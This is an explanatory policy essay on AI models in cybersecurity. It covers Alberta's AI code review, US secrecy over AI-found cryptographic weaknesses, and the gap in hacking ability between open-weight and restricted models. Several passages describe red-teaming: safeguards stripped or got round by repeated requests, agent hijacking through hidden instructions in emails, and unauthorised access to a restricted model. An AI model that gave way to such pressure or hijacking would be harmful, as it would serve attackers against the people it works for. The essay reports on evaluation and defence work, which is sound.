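Alberta's Ministry of Technology and Innovation maintains about 1,280 applications for all 27 provincial ministries, including systems for social services and fighting wildfires. Most of the code had never had a systematic security review. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the ministry used Claude Opus and Sonnet. *Alberta government uses Claude to check its code* (Hemmadi, 2026) confirms that these models were commercially available.

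About 50 AI agents scanned every code repository the province owns, a total of 466 million lines, in 20 hours. They first ran a rules engine, a program that looks for known patterns of bad code, and then reviewed what it had flagged. They gave the file and line of each finding so that a developer could check it. The scan found problems that conventional automated tools had missed.

Claude could often write and test a fix as well. Where a system had no automated tests to show whether a patch was safe, Claude wrote them first. It also rebuilt some systems in newer programming languages. Some jobs took as little as four or five days, including rebuilding a 25-year-old subsidy portal that had originally taken five months to build. The ministry's engineers reviewed and approved every patch before release.

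Alberta's team estimates that the review would otherwise have taken about six and a half years. The agents averaged about 130 lines a second each, which suggests that the rules engine did much of the reading and the models concentrated on what it flagged. People doing the review would also use automated tools, so comparing the scan with a purely manual review would exaggerate how much time the AI saved.

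The savings are also uncertain. Hemmadi reports the province's claim that AI can cut the cost of modernising its systems from $2 billion to 5% of that. BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* instead gives $2 billion as the possible cost of a similar process led by people. Part of the saving has yet to happen. For example, one ministry plans to replace 185 old applications with 16 new ones.

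Anthropic's account omits the number of vulnerabilities found, the share that were false alarms and the number fixed, so the case is weak evidence of how much safer the systems became. It does show that a government can scan its code very quickly with a public model.

The 20-hour scan was a tiny part of the project. The province's press release, republished as AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, describes 18 months of work in which the ministry built its own AI tools. The province also trained more than 2,000 public servants through an online academy. With early access to a Mythos model, the ministry might have found more flaws, but it would still have needed most of the 18 months to prepare its tools and staff.

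Alberta had some advantages that many public bodies lack. It owned the source code, employed engineers who could review patches, and had one ministry in charge of everyone's systems. A town council that rents its software from several suppliers could not copy the project, whatever AI model it had. Alberta has published 21 technical papers on its methods, which may save better-equipped governments some of the preparation.

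### Depending on American companies and American approval

Alberta could buy its models without asking the US government, but it still depends on an American company. A foreign public body that wants access to Anthropic's top tier must also pass Anthropic's joint review with the US government, though Anthropic says the two are working to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad.

Foreign governments may also depend on the United States to learn what AI has found. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

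According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), private discussions had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US agencies that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused it.

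On 2 December, the NSA publicly warned operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. US agencies also stressed that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

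Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. But it referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, reports that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines. It is not clear what the Commission or the German authorities knew before the public warning.

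There is a good case for keeping the details secret. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and replacing encryption across a government can take years. Each additional government that knows the details makes a leak more likely. The companies say the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, so other countries can protect themselves without knowing the details.

The secrecy makes it harder to decide what to protect first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, a ministry in another country can't tell whether it needs to move as fast as the companies or can follow the British timetable. It also can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

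This dependence is more uncomfortable because the NSA also spies, which can involve breaking other countries' codes. A weakness in widely used encryption could be valuable to it as long as foreign governments keep using that encryption. Nobody has shown that the NSA is exploiting these discoveries, but other governments have no independent way to check. Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge the security of their digital infrastructure.

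Foreign agencies may also not know which models they are missing. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. A foreign agency could plan its defences around a model that never becomes available, and not learn why.

A government can reduce some of these risks by building its own testing institute, as Britain has, and by writing software that can switch between models. In his memorandum, Trump tells American agencies to use several suppliers for much the same reason. But a second American supplier gives a foreign government little protection against an order from Washington that applies to both suppliers.

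## Open-weight release compared with restricted release

A downloaded copy of an AI model keeps working whatever its developer or a government later decides. On 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. By December, another Chinese open-weight model had matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, in simulated attacks on company networks.

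### Access, control and cost

| | Restricted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of access | Chosen users first; others apply or wait | Anyone, on the day of publication |
| Privacy | Requests pass through the developer or a cloud company, which may keep records | The model can run entirely on the user's machines |
| Reproducibility | The developer can change or retire the model | Anyone can repeat a test on the same weights |
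| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Impossible |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and bans | Users can remove them |
| Cost | The developer's price | Hardware and electricity, or a hosting company's price |
| Hacking ability | The highest available | Roughly four to seven months behind |

Some of these features help both researchers and attackers. The developer cannot change or withdraw a model that someone has downloaded, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on it a year later, and a criminal can keep using it.

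Testers can get different results from the same weights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and checked the setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. The model scored 21.4% on a test of exploit writing. Two weeks later, a joint assessment with AISI, published by CAISI (2026), reported a score of 24% on the same test. The scores probably differ because the testers ran the model differently.

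Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse some requests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions but attempted all ten exploit-writing tasks in a test of its safeguards. Anyone running the model can also retrain it to stop refusing. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused requests, AISI got it to comply just by repeating them a few times.

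Open models are usually cheaper to run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for about half the money, but V4-Pro did much less well, so its low price per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a successful attack. Users who want complete privacy also need their own hardware. For GLM-5.2, that means eight H200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, according to Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*.

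### Writing exploits

CAISI tested exploit writing with ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test from 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript component. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The 16 possible goals range from reaching the faulty code, through reading and overwriting memory, to running the attacker's own code. The score is the percentage of these goals that the model achieves across all the flaws.

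ExploitBench measures what an attacker could do with a published patch against people who haven't installed it, so the model doesn't have to find the vulnerability. The benchmark is therefore most relevant to hospitals and factories that patch slowly.

The overall percentages don't show the large difference between models at the most dangerous end of the scale, where a model uses a flaw to run its own code. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview did this with 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 with only one. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% overall but never ran its own code. The strongest closed models in that comparison did so with 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives their average overall score as 76.2%.

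For an ordinary attacker, however, the practical gap was smaller than the difference in scores. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level filters switched off. An attacker who bought access to Opus 4.8 would have faced those filters, and couldn't have bought access to Mythos Preview at all, whereas anyone with the hardware could use GLM-5.2's full capabilities.

### Semgrep's test of finding flaws

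Open models came closer to closed ones at finding flaws. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test on insecure direct object references, flaws in which a program gives out a record without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. For example, a customer might change the number in a web address and see somebody else's account. These flaws are hard to detect automatically because they consist of a missing check rather than a dangerous command.

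Semgrep scored each tool with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of its reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the real flaws that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a tool reports ten flaws in code that contains 14, and seven of the reports are correct. Its precision is 70%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 58%.

GLM-5.2 scored 39% and cost about $0.17 per flaw found. Semgrep reports 32% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but its detailed results list 37% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 therefore led Claude Code's best result by only two points. The other open-weight models scored between 17% and 23%.

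Semgrep warned that the results came from one run of one task on one dataset, and were not a like-for-like comparison of the models. The models ran in different harnesses (the software that gives code to a model and guides it through a task). Semgrep's own product, which directs the model to the relevant parts of a program, scored 53% to 61% with two closed models. The harness probably mattered more than the choice of model.

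For *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep later scanned one collection of code five times each with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. Both models found an average of 14% of the known flaws per scan. GLM-5.2's findings varied more, so over all five scans it found about six of the 27 flaws, while Opus 4.8 found four. This suggests that the two models were roughly equal on this task, and that the result of a single scan can depend heavily on luck.

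GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, showed the same split between finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reported a cost saving of about six-sevenths, although the newest closed models still detected more flaws.

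### The gap in months

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. Across 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it uses fewer tests. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

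Other groups have reached similar figures. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and finds GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Across AI abilities in general, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

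AISI warned in July that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those advances were unusually large, so open models might have taken longer to catch up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that they had not. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

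The two models attacked three new simulated networks. On one, a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 came close to completing. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model is better. As before, nobody was defending the small company network. It was more realistic than the 32-step one, with antivirus software on every machine, and AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

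| Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on a simulated network, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, December 2026 | 4 months to launch, 5 to publication of weights |

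Closed models have since improved. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and each failure cost about the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would pay around $140 per success. A criminal group could easily afford either amount.

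### How long a restriction can matter

For attackers who depend on open-weight models, the gap is roughly the longest head start that restriction can give defenders. In that time, defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and get users to install them. Suppose a partner finds a flaw one month after getting a restricted model and ships a patch two weeks later. A factory that installs patches every three months might not be protected until four and a half months after the model's release. A four-month gap would then leave the factory exposed for two weeks. A seven-month gap would leave time to spare for this flaw, but might be too short for one found in the fourth month.

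The head start may be longer if outsiders can't copy the restricted model. Chinese developers are suspected of distilling American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both of which were on general sale. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. A model that only vetted partners can use gives copiers fewer outputs to train on. Mythos 5 is a poor test of this, because Anthropic was selling the same model with filters as Fable 5.

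### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Attackers who gain access to a restricted model don't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. An unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing (VKTR). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor, and that the group then guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

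The group had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Fortune published its article on 23 April. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

This was much less serious than a theft of the weights would have been. The model ran on computers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, so Anthropic could cut the group off once it found out how it was getting in, and could check any records of the group's requests to see what it had done. Thieves with their own copy of the weights could have used it in secret indefinitely. Still, the case shows that even a very small programme can let in unauthorised users on its first day. Admitting more defenders also gives intruders more ways in, because each organisation brings more employees, contractors and accounts.

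### Evidence of attackers using open models

There is little public evidence that attackers used open-weight models in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers at the security company Dream found "open-source AI agents". An agent is a program that directs a model through a series of steps, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model as easily as an open one. Axios doesn't name the model, so the attack isn't a confirmed use of an open-weight model.

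Attackers' use of closed models is better documented. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that in 2025 Anthropic exposed Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic ran the model, so it could see what the hackers were doing. When attackers run a model on their own machines, the victim may find the malicious commands without learning which model generated them. The lack of confirmed cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using them.

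It is too early to judge the effects of the most capable open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public only since November, and investigations of break-ins often take months.

### The case that restriction now burdens defenders

Saxe doubts that attackers are short of unknown flaws and worries more about AI agents that work in secret. He argues that before GLM-5.2, a criminal who wanted a capable agent had to keep opening fake accounts with American companies, get around the model's refusals, and leave a record that could expose the criminal's methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed all of these obstacles. Saxe expects a black market in access to unfiltered open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. He thinks such models could help with fraud, scams and every stage of an intrusion.

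Most defenders could not use Mythos, even though Anthropic's staff could monitor it for misuse around the clock. Saxe would accept some attackers gaining access to monitored models if that helped defenders adopt AI sooner.

This is a stronger argument for the general release of closed models than for publishing weights. If the risk of being watched held attackers back, a monitored service is less useful to them than the same model available for download.

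In June, the R Street Institute wrote that attackers' access to models as capable as those at the frontier was "no longer theoretical". CAISI's July results contradict this for exploit writing. The claim was premature when measured against Mythos Preview, but by December open models had caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

Excluded defenders can download open models too, a fact that gets too little weight in both arguments. If attackers are using GLM-5.2, a company without Mythos can use it as well, along with filtered American models that are better at many tasks. Restricted release then puts partners ahead of those attackers and leaves other defenders about level with them. However, some companies and public bodies can't afford the hardware or ban Chinese software, and attackers don't have to follow such bans.

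Open models also weren't a full substitute for a restricted one in cyber defence. The Chinese firms in Mosk's study could use models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others, but their published vulnerabilities rose far less than those of Glasswing partners.

### The case for a few months' delay

AISI describes the gap between restricted and open-weight models as time to prepare before anyone can use today's strongest hacking abilities without safeguards. Even in a few months, the makers of widely used browsers and operating systems can fix flaws that would otherwise remain when open models catch up. Just Security accepts that restriction "only buys time", but considers that time useful.

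Restricting a model is also easier to reverse than publishing its weights, because a developer can release a restricted model later but cannot recall published weights. This is a good reason to begin with restriction when the harm is uncertain. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline the evening it received the government's order. Z.ai could not do this with GLM-5.2, and acknowledged before publishing GLM-5.3 that it would lose control over how people altered or used the model.

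The argument from irreversibility is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can patch millions of computers within days of finding a flaw, but the human body has no equivalent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested. Just Security notes that Glasswing's approach suits cyber risks unusually well and that other dangers may need a different response.

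One company's restraint helps only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model, as with GPT-2. Just Security therefore argues that safeguards must cover every model with dangerous abilities, including open Chinese models. That would require regulation and international negotiation. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. An American rule could bind American companies but couldn't remove copies already downloaded abroad.

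The security case for restricting a model weakens once a comparable open model appears. Since November, limits on Mythos 5 have done little to stop a well-equipped attacker from carrying out the kind of network attack AISI tested. Limiting its help with exploits may still be justified, because Kimi K3 was far behind in July and AISI's December comparison didn't use ExploitBench. The case for restricting newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger, since no open model has yet matched their results on AISI's hardest network.

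### What open weights have made possible

The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model in 2026 was at Hugging Face, whose security team used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

The German security firm SRLabs ran a small version of the Chinese model Qwen3.6 on a Mac laptop to review the code of a financial app and a voting app. The main purpose was privacy, since the source code never left the laptop. The model reported about as many problems as Claude Opus 4.6 and a larger open model, including some that they had missed, though a similar number of reports doesn't mean similar accuracy. SRLabs concluded that a local model could almost match the cloud models, but only with well-designed software around it. It recommended using local and cloud models together without sending the source code to the cloud.

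Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Like Anthropic, it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This helps projects that can't get access to a restricted model, but it also adds to the reports that maintainers must handle.

Some safety research depends on access to model weights. Anthropic's experiment with AI agents on alignment relied on open Qwen models, and some of the work of AISI's model transparency team needs access to weights.

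Government testers also benefit from open weights. CAISI used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to study agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When it used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open models but less time than the American closed ones. CAISI could run these tests without getting Z.ai's permission or showing Z.ai its test questions.

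### Delayed publication and vetted hosts

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, announcing on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments and the company strengthened its safeguards. It published the weights in late August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable security models.

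A two-week delay before release gives partners time to find some flaws and perhaps patch their own online services, but many companies would not have time to write a fix, test it and get customers to install it. Extra safeguards would also do little against attackers, who can remove them once the weights are published. The delay may be most useful for giving testers a chance to discover an unexpected danger while the developer can still reconsider the release.

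Moonshot's releases gave testers a similar opportunity. It offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their assessment on 23 July and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or network attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence. A licence can restrict how law-abiding companies use a model, but it is unlikely to deter criminals.

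A delay of four to six months would give defenders much more time but would be commercially costly. If a rival published a better model in the meantime, as it might, the delay would not have protected anyone.

A developer could also give the weights to vetted hosts, such as universities, cloud companies or government laboratories, but not to the public. Researchers there could study the model's internals, keep their data away from the developer and continue using the same version for years. The developer could require the hosts to check users and keep records.

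Every host would need security strong enough to prevent theft, because a single stolen copy could turn the arrangement into an open-weight release. Small companies and independent researchers would depend on a host's approval, as they now depend on the developer's. No developer of a leading open-weight model seems to have tried this yet, so there is no evidence on how many researchers it would reach or how well the hosts would protect the weights.
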